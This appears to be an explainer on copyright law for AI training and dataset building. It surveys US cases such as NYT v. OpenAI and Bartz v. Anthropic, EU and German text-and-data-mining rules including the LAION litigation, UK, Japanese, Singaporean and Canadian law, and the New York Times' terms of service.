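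Ross's search engine showed customers passages from judicial opinions, which have no copyright. It never showed them headnotes and generated no text of its own. Under the theory of non-expressive use, that should have been a strong defence. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Judge Bibas for barely explaining why Ross differed from Google Books and HathiTrust. In Sag's reading, the closest Bibas came to an explanation was his observation that Ross found relevant opinions for its users much as Westlaw does. Ross's direct competition with Westlaw seems to have counted for more than the absence of headnotes from its output.

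Commentators disagree about how far the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reaches. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) argues that the reasoning applies to generative AI too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision on an issue that comes before fair use, the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language, but much less for news articles, because reporters can write the same story in many ways.

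The other two rulings came from San Francisco within days of each other in June 2025, and both favoured AI companies on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books used to develop its Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned some and downloaded millions more from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). He called the training "spectacularly" transformative and found it reasonable to copy entire books. Anthropic settled the piracy claims that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

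In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on copies of their books taken from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria found the use highly transformative. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that, in his view, the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had offered no evidence of it. His ruling leaves other authors free to bring better evidence. He suggested they might point to models' ability to produce endless competing works, and he thought the market for news articles might be more vulnerable to such indirect competition than other markets.

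Alsup had rejected that idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison didn't fit because a machine can produce far more than a class of children. The judges also disagreed about licence fees. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for legal AI training data. Alsup and Chhabria did not think authors were entitled to a market for training licences. Chhabria found the argument circular because the owner loses a fee only if the law already requires the user to pay one.

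### The publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Times sued in December 2023. It now shares the case with the publishers of the Daily News and seven other newspapers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, of which 6,030,928 are Times articles from 1928 to 2024. OpenAI says that the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the works in its training data, and that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million or so.

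On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute. The publishers want him to find copying at five stages: acquisition, training, fetching pages to answer users, the answers themselves, and one stage that is redacted in the public version. To limit the argument over what counts as a copy, the Times and the Daily News publishers seek judgment only on articles for which at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of sixteen words.

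OpenAI's case rests largely on how rarely its models repeat an article. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The longest passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words long. In a second study, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced over 68,000 answers, none of which reproduced an article. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models the public cannot use. By OpenAI's account, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

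These figures are good evidence that ordinary users do not read old newspapers through ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence about what the models contain, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests. If the 2.6% rate held across the Times's six million articles, it would amount to about 157,000 articles. OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that researchers extracted in the Google Books case. That is a fair comparison of amounts, but Google wasn't selling a product that generates text.

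The publishers filed their reply on 23 October. They argue that the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise, so the companies had no good reason to take it. They also argue that the defendants carry the burden of proof on market harm. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times distinguishes its case from Bartz and Kadrey because the authors in those cases did not show that AI outputs competed with their books, while the Times says it can show such competition with its own work.

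Copyright does not protect the facts in news articles, which poses a problem for that claim. In an earlier ruling in the litigation, Stein found that certain chatbot summaries of news articles did not infringe. The summaries repeated unprotected elements and differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure. He contrasted them with summaries of novels, which can copy setting, plot and characters (Hussain and Gordils, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Stein was deciding whether outputs were similar enough to infringe, and he expressly left fair use open.

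### The evidence of market harm

In September 2026 the court unsealed internal emails and analyses from both companies. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*, report that Microsoft found click-through rates to the Times and the Daily News sites were 83 to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine.

Emails and testimony from OpenAI and Microsoft executives also suggest that chatbots substitute for publishers' work. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive, period" and an existential threat to publishers. A Microsoft executive wrote of a "doom loop" that would hurt both the models and the web. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbots had substituted for visits to the original source by giving people the information directly.

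OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, examined individual users' data and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not affect their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI adds that the Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025 and that its revenue has grown. That growth does not rule out harm, since the Times might otherwise have grown faster. Goldfarb's study is stronger evidence, and OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised it without producing their own empirical analysis.

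Goldfarb's finding and the click-through figures can both be true, because Goldfarb studied ChatGPT and the figures come from Copilot. A click-through rate also does not measure lost visits, since some people who ask Copilot a question would never have searched for the answer. Under Google Books, lost visits count against fair use only if the publishers can connect them to the use of their writing. If people stop visiting because a chatbot has told them when a hurricane will land, they have taken only a fact, which copyright does not protect.

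The publishers' market dilution argument does not depend on any particular article appearing in an answer. They calculate from OpenAI's prices that generating a million 500-word news-style articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each, and they describe one operation that runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees. This shows that flooding the market would be cheap, but it does not yet show how many readers or advertisers the Times has lost to such sites, which is the kind of evidence Judge Chhabria found missing in Kadrey.

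### The government, Wikimedia and the October briefs

The Department of Justice intervened on 1 September, three days before the motions, to argue that training on written works is "exceedingly transformative". It warned that a licensing requirement would leave the field to the few companies that could afford the fees, would mostly benefit large established publishers, and would help foreign competitors. Its argument covers only the training stage and is about text, but it gives the example of a small publisher using a language model to generate a picture for an article that might otherwise need a photographer or a licence. The department presents this as a benefit to competition, but a photographer could cite the same example as evidence of market harm.

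The publishers answered on 28 September that the statement deserves "no weight at all". According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they object that the department wrote it before seeing the parties' evidence and ignored the Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training. Both complaints are reasonable, and Stein has to decide the question himself regardless. The publishers also argue that the department departed from the White House's March 2026 framework, which encourages licensing. This is harder to accept because the framework also takes the position that training on copyrighted material is lawful.

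Outside groups filed briefs for both sides during the autumn. On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that supported it, by library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Sag and others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI left out the briefs for the publishers. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had asked the day before to file in support of neither party. Wikimedia thinks that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

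Separately from training, ChatGPT fetches web pages to answer questions about recent topics. It turns the question into a search query, receives links and short snippets from Bing, requests the pages that look relevant, and writes an answer from them. OpenAI defends this as extracting facts, and says that over 96% of the disputed copies were only Bing's snippets. It also claims that publishers who had not yet blocked its program through robots.txt had given implied permission. The judge in Meltwater rejected a similar argument, but OpenAI replies that publishers can now block one kind of crawler and admit another, which the defendant in that case had not shown.

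Wikimedia's distinction between training and fetching also affects the evidence. The click-through figures describe a chatbot that answers from current pages. Most of the training material is much older. The Times published more than 95% of the articles in its claim before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981. If Stein treats the two acts separately, the click-through figures, which are the publishers' most striking evidence, may mainly show harm from fetching. The publishers would then need to show harm from training another way, probably through lost licences or dilution. Stein had not ruled on the motions by 2 November.

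### What the publishers could win

A copyright owner who cannot prove a financial loss may ask for statutory damages, which run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The minimum is about $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works, and about $4.7 billion for the 6.3 million articles that OpenAI says the publishers' experts found in the training data.

Two rules could reduce these totals. Statutory damages are generally available only for works that the owner registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. The Copyright Act also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and the parties disagree about whether this applies to a newspaper. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages are calculated per article, not per issue. At $750 or more per work, the Times's six million articles would bring at least $4.5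 billion if each counted separately. A daily paper published from 1928 to 2024 has roughly 35,000 issues, which would bring about $26 million at $750 each.

### What an academic dataset builder can take from this

The defendants in all three training rulings were companies, not university researchers, and Ross lost mainly because it was building a rival product. A researcher who copies news to study captioning has a better claim on purpose, because the statute mentions research and nonprofit education, and on market harm, because the result does not compete with newspapers. The publishers' argument that OpenAI did not need news for its general model also helps the researcher, who can hardly study how journalists caption photographs without news.

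A research purpose does not automatically make copying fair use, however. The Copyright Alliance cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files, partly because publishers already offered licences for such copies. Texaco was a business, so the case does not settle the matter for a university. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a university-based data supplier, has distributed the New York Times Annotated Corpus, with more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, under a licence for non-commercial education, research and technology development. Anyone who scraped articles already in the corpus would have to explain why the licence was inadequate. The publishers say that OpenAI also obtained this corpus, which gives other copyright owners a reason to be wary of research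 licences.

How the builder gets the material also matters. In Bartz, Judge Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that the library of pirated books was not, so a lawful purpose may not excuse obtaining the material illegally. The publishers make a similar argument about articles behind paywalls.

The rulings provide much less support for sharing the files. The Second Circuit approved Google's scans partly because the public could not read them, and the libraries that downloaded copies had supplied the books themselves. None of the three training rulings involved photographs, so a dataset builder who applies them to photographs is arguing by analogy.

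A university also faces a different financial risk. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages for the 444,914 articles in NYTimes800k would come to about $334 million if the Times had registered every article in time and each counted as a separate work. But the Copyright Act requires courts to waive statutory damages when an employee of a nonprofit educational institution, library or archive, acting within the scope of the job, had reasonable grounds to believe that the copying was fair use. The waiver covers reproducing a work but does not mention distributing it.

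## What the law allows for research and data mining outside the United States

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, unlike the United States, have statutory exceptions for text and data mining, so dataset builders in those places can check the conditions before downloading anything. Canada has no such exception and relies on fair dealing, which resembles fair use but covers only purposes listed in the statute. Copyright is territorial, and the law of the country where the copying happens usually applies. For example, if a team in Hamburg downloads a Chicago newspaper's pages to a Hamburg server, German law would usually apply.

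### Articles 3 and 4 of the EU directive

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research bodies copy works for this purpose, and Article 4 lets anyone do so on less favourable terms. Member states had to write both articles into their own laws, as Germany did in sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act.

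| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, and heritage institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Access | The organisation must have lawful access to the work | The work must be lawfully accessible |
| How long copies may be kept | For research, including checking results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |
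| Can the owner opt out? | No | Yes, by an express reservation of rights |
| Can a contract forbid the copying? | No, such a term is unenforceable | Yes, the directive does not prevent it |

A research organisation is a university, institute or similar body whose main goal is research, or education that includes research. It must work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It may work with companies, but it falls outside Article 3 if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. The directive does not similarly define scientific research. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more* notes that EU legislation has given research special treatment for over 30 years with little formal definition of it. Courts have therefore had to decide whether assembling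 a dataset is in itself research.

Lawful access includes open web pages and material behind a subscription. If a university library subscribes to a newspaper archive, its researchers may mine the material the subscription covers, even if the contract forbids mining. The publisher may still protect its servers, for example by limiting download speeds, as long as it goes no further than security requires.

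The rule on keeping copies matters more to a dataset builder than to someone who runs a single analysis. Article 3 lets a university keep a corpus so that others can check its findings. Article 4 is a poor fit for a standing archive because it gives a company no ground for keeping files once it has finished mining them, and German law expressly requires deletion at that point. Both provisions cover only copying and extraction, so neither allows a builder to post the news articles for download.

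Under Article 4, an owner must reserve rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", which for online content means in machine-readable form. A recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the directive, lists a website's terms and conditions as one possible means. But a program can download terms written in ordinary prose without being able to tell what they forbid.

### The press publishers' right and the database right

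Article 15 of the EU directive also lets press publishers based in the EU control how online services, such as search engines and news aggregators, use their publications. The right lasts for two years from the 1 January after publication, so it covers an article published in March 2025 until the end of 2027. It does not cover hyperlinks, very short extracts, or private and non-commercial uses by individuals.

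Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who gives the EU's highest court independent advice on its cases, discussed the publishers' right in November 2026 while examining a Belgian law on payments to publishers. He considers that a service which reuses an article already on the publisher's site commits a separate act that the publisher may refuse (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). A university research group is probably not an online service in this sense, and the mining exceptions apply to the right in any case.

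The database right, which dates from 1996, protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. For 15 years the maker can forbid others to extract a substantial part. The Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about British horse-racing data, that money spent on creating the data does not count toward that investment. A newspaper mostly creates its articles, so its claim to this right may have to rest on the cost of assembling and checking the archive. Articles 3 and 4 also permit extraction from databases.

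### Robert Kneschke against LAION

Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, offered one of his pictures through Bigstock, a stock agency that shows watermarked previews on its website and sells licences for the clean versions. Since at least January 2021 the agency's terms had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site. In the second half of 2021 LAION, a German non-profit association, downloaded the preview of Kneschke's photograph while building LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs.

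LAION started with data from Common Crawl, which contained the addresses of pictures and the descriptions that websites had attached to them. Its software downloaded each picture, compared it with its description and discarded pairs that did not match well enough. For the rest, it recorded the address and the description, so the published dataset contains links but no picture files. Kneschke therefore sued over the download, not the release, and sought an injunction against copying the photograph to create training datasets.

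On 27 September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim, although it found that LAION had copied the photograph without permission and that the exception for temporary copies did not apply. LAION argued that its program deleted the files automatically, but the judges answered that LAION had downloaded them deliberately for analysis and had itself programmed the deletion. A dataset builder who plans to download, check and delete files therefore cannot rely on deletion alone to excuse the download.

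Section 60d, the German version of Article 3, did excuse it. The court reasoned that research includes preparatory steps towards later knowledge, such as creating a dataset that researchers can use to train models. LAION gave the dataset away, so its purpose was non-commercial even if companies also used it. Kneschke argued that a private company had financed the dataset and put its employees into important positions, but the judges found this insufficient to show that the company had decisive influence.

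The judges also distinguished between creating a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to make pictures. Kneschke's lawyers had argued that the download served to produce competing images. The court answered that nobody assembling a dataset can foresee how well the training will work or what the model will produce. It added that hardly any mining would be lawful otherwise, since someone might always train a competing model on the results. This reasoning protects the dataset builder, so the photographer would have to pursue whoever trains the model.

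The first court doubted that LAION could have relied on section 44b, the German version of Article 4, but it did not need to decide the point. It was inclined to treat the agency's terms as machine-readable because AI systems can understand ordinary language, and it noted that LAION's own software had to process the text of billions of descriptions.

The appeal court did decide it, in LAION's favour. According to *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's own account of its judgment of 10 December 2025, the court accepted that Kneschke could rely on a reservation made by his agency. But he had not shown that programs could interpret such a text in the second half of 2021, so the reservation was not machine-readable and section 44b covered the download as well. The court also upheld the research defence under section 60d. heise online's *AI Training* explains that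 owners cannot reserve their rights against that section.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, describes the arguments. Kneschke's lawyer said data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining because it produces information about whether the image and text match. The German statute favours LAION on this point because Section 44b, which CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces in English, defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works. But the German wording must follow the directive, which doesn't specify a number, and presiding judge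 Thomas Koch said the court must refer open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would probably delay the final answer by a year or more. Until then, the two Hamburg judgments are the best authority in Europe for downloading photographs to check them against their captions, as builders of news captioning datasets do. The judgments do not cover everything these builders might want, because LAION kept no picture files in its dataset and a captioning team usually needs to keep them.

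### When a reservation is machine-readable

The Hamburg appeal court held that a program must be able to interpret the reservation, not just load its text, and therefore leave the material alone without human help. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) stresses that the court judged this by the technology of 2021 and doubts that it would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. Language models can now read a page of terms at tiny cost, so a company that relies on Article 4 in 2026 would be unwise to ignore a prohibition just because it is written in plain German or English.

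Other European courts have also disagreed about what form a reservation must take. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held, in a case between the publisher DPG Media and HowardsHome, that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a scraping ban on a public policy page. Neither case was about AI training.

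Technical standards might settle the matter better than judges can, but Open Future counts several rival schemes for expressing a reservation, and a working group on a common vocabulary has made little progress. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament in July that AI companies that sign its code of practice commit to using crawlers that respect robots.txt. The Commission is also running a process to agree on further protocols. The code is for providers of general-purpose models, so it does not bind a university group. For a builder who depends on Article 4, honouring robots.txt is the minimum precaution.

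### GEMA, Like Company and the limits of the exceptions

The LAION judgments left the question of training open, but a Munich court had addressed it a month before the Hamburg appeal ruling. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the court found that the model had memorised the lyrics. According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), memorised text counts as a reproduction because it is physically fixed in the model and can be made perceptible again, if only indirectly.

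The court accepted that the mining exception covers the copies that go into a training set. It refused to extend the exception to lyrics that stay in the model, because keeping a whole text is not the same as extracting information from it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Deutschland fällt wegweisendes Urheberrechtsurteil gegen OpenAI* summarises the judgment more broadly, as a finding that training on lyrics without a licence breaks German law. A model that retained nothing recognisable would be harder to challenge under the court's reasoning. The risk of retention is greater for lyrics, which many websites copy, than for most regional reporting. OpenAI appealed.

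In July 2026 the same Munich court went further and ordered a defendant to stop copying five songs and the chorus of a sixth to train a music generator (LG München I, 2026). The order expressly includes copying in the United States. If higher courts accept this, moving servers abroad will not always put a project beyond the reach of German courts.

Like Company, which runs news portals in Hungary, sued Google over its chatbot, now called Gemini. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* recounts that someone asked the chatbot to summarise an article on one of the portals about the singer Kozsó's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and it gave a detailed answer. The Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice had not ruled by early December 2026, but Advocate General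 Szpunar delivered an opinion on 3 November. The judges often follow such opinions but are not bound by them.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions, since nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He nevertheless took the view that the exception in Article 4 generally covers the copying involved in training a language model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers still may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Szpunar describes some of his views as provisional and reserves the right to refine them in later cases (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

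The advice on chatbot answers is less favourable to Google. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the press publishers' right, like copyright, does not cover facts. A chatbot that fetches an article may infringe these rights if it bypasses a paywall or another effective barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has taken no credible and effective measures to prevent it.

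Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, warned against a rash decision. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned of a licensing economy in which multinationals supply AI as a service and creators still do not get a fair share. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticizes the opinion for making 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is the central assumption. This is a serious objection to relying on opt-outs, because a newspaper that needs readers from Google may be unable to refuse Google's crawler, whatever rights the directive gives it. The objection matters less for academic copying, because newspapers do not depend on universities for traffic.

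### Section 29A and the unfinished British reform

The United Kingdom left the EU without adopting the 2019 directive and has its own exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, in force since June 2014. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The exception applies regardless of the researcher's employer, so an independent scholar can use it. A company developing a product cannot, because its purpose is commercial. Each copy must carry a sufficient acknowledgement, normally the title and author, unless that is impossible for practical reasons. Keeping headlines and bylines with scraped articles helps meet this requirement and makes the corpus more useful.

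Owners cannot opt out of section 29A. A contract term is unenforceable to the extent that it would prevent or restrict copying that the section permits, so a publisher's ban on text mining does not stop a qualifying researcher. Publishers might argue that a rule against bots governs use of the server, not copying. That argument seems weak where copying is only practical with a program, but it is stronger where a scraper slows down the site.

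The limits on what researchers may do with their copies are tighter than in Germany. Under the Act, copyright is infringed if "the copy is transferred to any other person" without the owner's authorisation, or if anyone uses it for a different purpose. Two universities working on one project cannot safely share a scraped corpus and may each have to make their own. If the researchers start a company, it cannot take over the files either. The section sets no deadline for deleting copies.

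In December 2024 the British government proposed a wider exception on the European model, which would let companies mine works unless the owner had reserved the rights. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against it. According to the government's progress statement of December 2025, 88% of respondents to the online questionnaire wanted licences to be required in all cases, and 3% supported the government's plan. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on copyright and AI, and by the time they did so in March 2026 they no longer had a preferred option. Section 29A is unchanged, so commercial developers in Britain still have no mining exception.

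*Getty Images v. Stability AI* did not settle what that means for training. Getty, a photo agency, alleged that Stability AI had copied millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned from parts of LAION-5B. During the 2025 trial in London, Getty dropped the training claim because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It continued to argue that the finished model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

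On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument because the model's weights did not store or reproduce any of Getty's works. She found only limited trade mark infringement, in cases where some versions of the model generated images with Getty or iStock watermarks. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

The Munich judgment came a week later and was based on different evidence, so it may not contradict the London one. In Munich the model returned the lyrics when prompted, whereas in London the parties did not dispute that the weights held no copies of the photographs at issue. Both courts may be right about their own facts, in which case a model's legal status depends on what it has memorised. That would be a problem for anyone who publishes a model, because no simple test shows that it has memorised nothing.

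### Japan, Singapore and Canada

Japan has the widest exception of any large economy. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits any use of a work, to the extent necessary, where the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments the work expresses. Data analysis is one of its examples. The article does not distinguish between universities and companies or allow owners to opt out.

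The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. In its 2024 guidance, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of a database sold for data analysis, which a developer may not copy for that purpose without paying. A photo agency that sells captioned pictures for machine learning would have a good claim, much stronger than that of a newspaper that merely dislikes scraping. The exception also does not apply if the developer intends people to enjoy the copied works, for example by training an image generator to reproduce the expression in particular photographs.

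Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 also allows commercial users to copy works for computational data analysis. This expressly includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, such as training it to recognise images. Users must have lawful access to the works, and getting round a paywall does not qualify. They may share copies only to verify the results or for collaborative research. Contract terms cannot exclude the exception. The Act supports sharing among researchers more clearly than British law does, but it still rules out offering the copies for public download.

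Canadian law permits fair dealing for listed purposes, which include research, private study and education. In *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that research deserves a "large and liberal interpretation" and can be commercial. The court listed six factors for deciding whether a dealing is fair: its purpose, its character, its amount, the alternatives to it, the nature of the work, and its effect on the work.

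Canada's Federal Court applied the rule to news in 2024. It held that staff at Parks Canada, a government agency, dealt fairly with articles from Blacklock's Reporter, a subscription news site, when they shared the password to a subscription that one of them had bought. The staff were reading a few articles about their own agency, not copying a whole archive. Major Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. A year later the court held that it had jurisdiction to hear the case, but it did not rule on fair dealing.

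### The same project in four cities

Suppose a university team wants 100,000 articles, with their photographs, from the open pages of twenty newspapers. It plans to train a model to study how captions identify people, keep the files so others can check the findings, and give a copy to a partner university. One newspaper forbids data mining in its robots.txt file and its terms. The team does all the copying on its own servers and sells nothing.

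| City | May the team copy the pages and train on them? | Can the objecting newspaper keep its pages out? | May the partner university have the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Yes, though memorised works are a risk | No | Yes, for the joint research |
| Lancaster | Very probably | No | Not without the owners' permission |
| Toronto | Probably, if a court finds it fair | Unclear | Unclear |
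| Tokyo | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owners | Not by objecting alone | Probably, for analysis |

The Hamburg team can share its copies because German law goes beyond the text of Article 3. Section 60d lets researchers make copies available to a defined group for joint research, and to individual outsiders who check the quality of that research, but access must end when the research or checking is finished. The partner may therefore use the copies during the project but would need its own legal grounds to keep them afterwards.

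In Lancaster the easiest course is for the partner to run the same scraper itself. By then some pages will have changed or disappeared, so the two corpora will not match exactly. This makes results harder for researchers to reproduce, and it does the newspapers little good, since each receives two rounds of requests instead of one.

The Toronto team has the least certainty, because no Canadian statute overrides contract terms for research and a judge would have to weigh the six factors. It also has the smallest financial risk of the common-law teams. For non-commercial infringement, a Canadian court may award statutory damages of 100 to 5,000 Canadian dollars in total for all the works in the proceedings. At the American minimum, damages for the same corpus could total $75 million. A Canadian owner could instead ask for its actual losses or an injunction, but the losses would be small for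 old articles on open pages.

In Tokyo, the photographs need more care than the articles. If an agency that supplied the wire photographs sells a captioned collection for machine learning, the team should license that collection or leave those pictures out. Otherwise, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act covers use by any method, which most commentators take to include supplying a dataset to others for analysis.

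The answers differ even more if the team later sells its model. In Hamburg it would have to rely on section 44b and remove the objecting newspaper. In Lancaster it could not use the corpus without every copyright owner's permission. In Toronto it could still claim a research purpose, but statutory damages would rise to between 500 and 20,000 dollars for each work. In Tokyo the sale would change almost nothing, because Article 30-4 depends on whether people will enjoy the works, not on whether anyone makes money.

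## Whether a publisher's terms of service bind a dataset builder

European, British and Singaporean law stops publishers from using contracts to override certain mining exceptions. The United States has no such rule, so whether a publisher's terms bind an American dataset builder depends on whether visiting a news site creates a contract and whether a court would enforce a promise not to scrape. The New York Times is a useful test because GoodNews and NYTimes800k both come from its pages, and it has rewritten its terms at least twice to deal with machine learning.

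### What The New York Times forbids

The New York Times' *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 20 January 2026. They cover anyone who uses the website, the apps, the RSS feeds (lists of new articles that programs can read) or the APIs (interfaces through which programs request data). These are the rules that matter most to a dataset builder:

| Section | Rule in January 2026 | When it first appeared |
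|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Content is for personal, non-commercial use | Before 2019 |
| 2.1 | Training AI, or supplying archived or cached datasets to others, does not count as non-commercial without written consent | August 2023 |
| 4.1(2) | No scraping or data mining | January 2019 |
| 4.1(3) | No use of content to develop software or to train AI | August 2023 |
| 4.1(4) | No ignoring robots.txt, and obeying it is not consent | After August 2023 |
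| 4.1(5) | No caching or archiving, except by public search engines | January 2019 |
| 4.1(8) | No text and data mining under Article 4 of the EU directive | After August 2023 |

Under section 2.1, a doctoral student's unpaid research no longer counts as non-commercial once the student trains a model on the articles without written consent, though most people would still call it that. This definition applies only within the contract. A judge weighing fair use still asks whether the copying was in fact commercial or for nonprofit education, and a British court applying section 29A would do the same.

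The scraping ban covers "data or information" as well as articles and pictures, so a script that collected only the dates of bridge closures would breach it. It also covers any manual process designed to mine or scrape the site, so copying by hand does not avoid the ban.

A builder who ignores robots.txt breaches the terms, but The New York Times adds that its "robots.txt notice does not constitute NYT's prior written consent". A builder whose crawler the file does not block would therefore still need permission to scrape.

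Section 4.1(8) reserves the newspaper's rights under Article 4 of the EU directive, but not under the research exception in Article 3.

The New York Times banned scraping in its terms of service before the dispute over chatbots. Its May 2018 terms limited readers to personal, non-commercial use but did not mention scraping. The New York Times' *Terms of Service* (2019), dated 3 January, added the bans on scraping and on caching or archiving. The *Terms of Service* (2021) kept both bans and made other changes, such as adding a waiver of class actions. The *Terms of Service* (2023), dated 25 August, added clauses on AI training and on supplying datasets, four months before the newspaper sued OpenAI.

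By January 2026 the newspaper had extended the training ban to fine-tuning and to "grounding" (feeding articles to a chatbot while it writes an answer). It had also narrowed the exception for search engines, which may now cache pages only to show links and short snippets not rewritten by AI.

NYTimes800k includes articles from as late as August 2019, so Tran and colleagues must have collected at least some of them after the scraping ban appeared. GoodNews covers 2010 to 2018, and Biten and colleagues may have finished collecting before the ban. The terms had no clause about AI training when either group collected its articles. Whether either group breached the terms depends on whether it had agreed to them.

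### When visiting a page counts as agreement

US courts generally treat a website's terms as a contract only if the user had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed agreement. Ticking a box beside "I agree" usually meets both requirements. Opening an account under a clear notice that doing so accepts the terms often does too. Reading a page is much weaker evidence of agreement, especially when the link to the terms is at the bottom of the page.

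In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller had cancelled a customer's order for two discounted tablets. Its website linked to the terms of service on every page, close to the buttons he had to press to order. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the terms did not bind him because he had not read them and nothing prompted him to.

A scraper is in a different position from a shopper, as *Register.com v. Verio* (2004) shows. Register.com, a domain name registrar, let the public look up domain owners' contact details. Verio ran a program every day to collect new names as sales leads. Register.com's conditions, which forbade mass marketing, appeared only after each search, and Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. The Second Circuit held that Verio was bound because it kept returning after it knew the conditions. The judge compared it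 to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only after the first bite.

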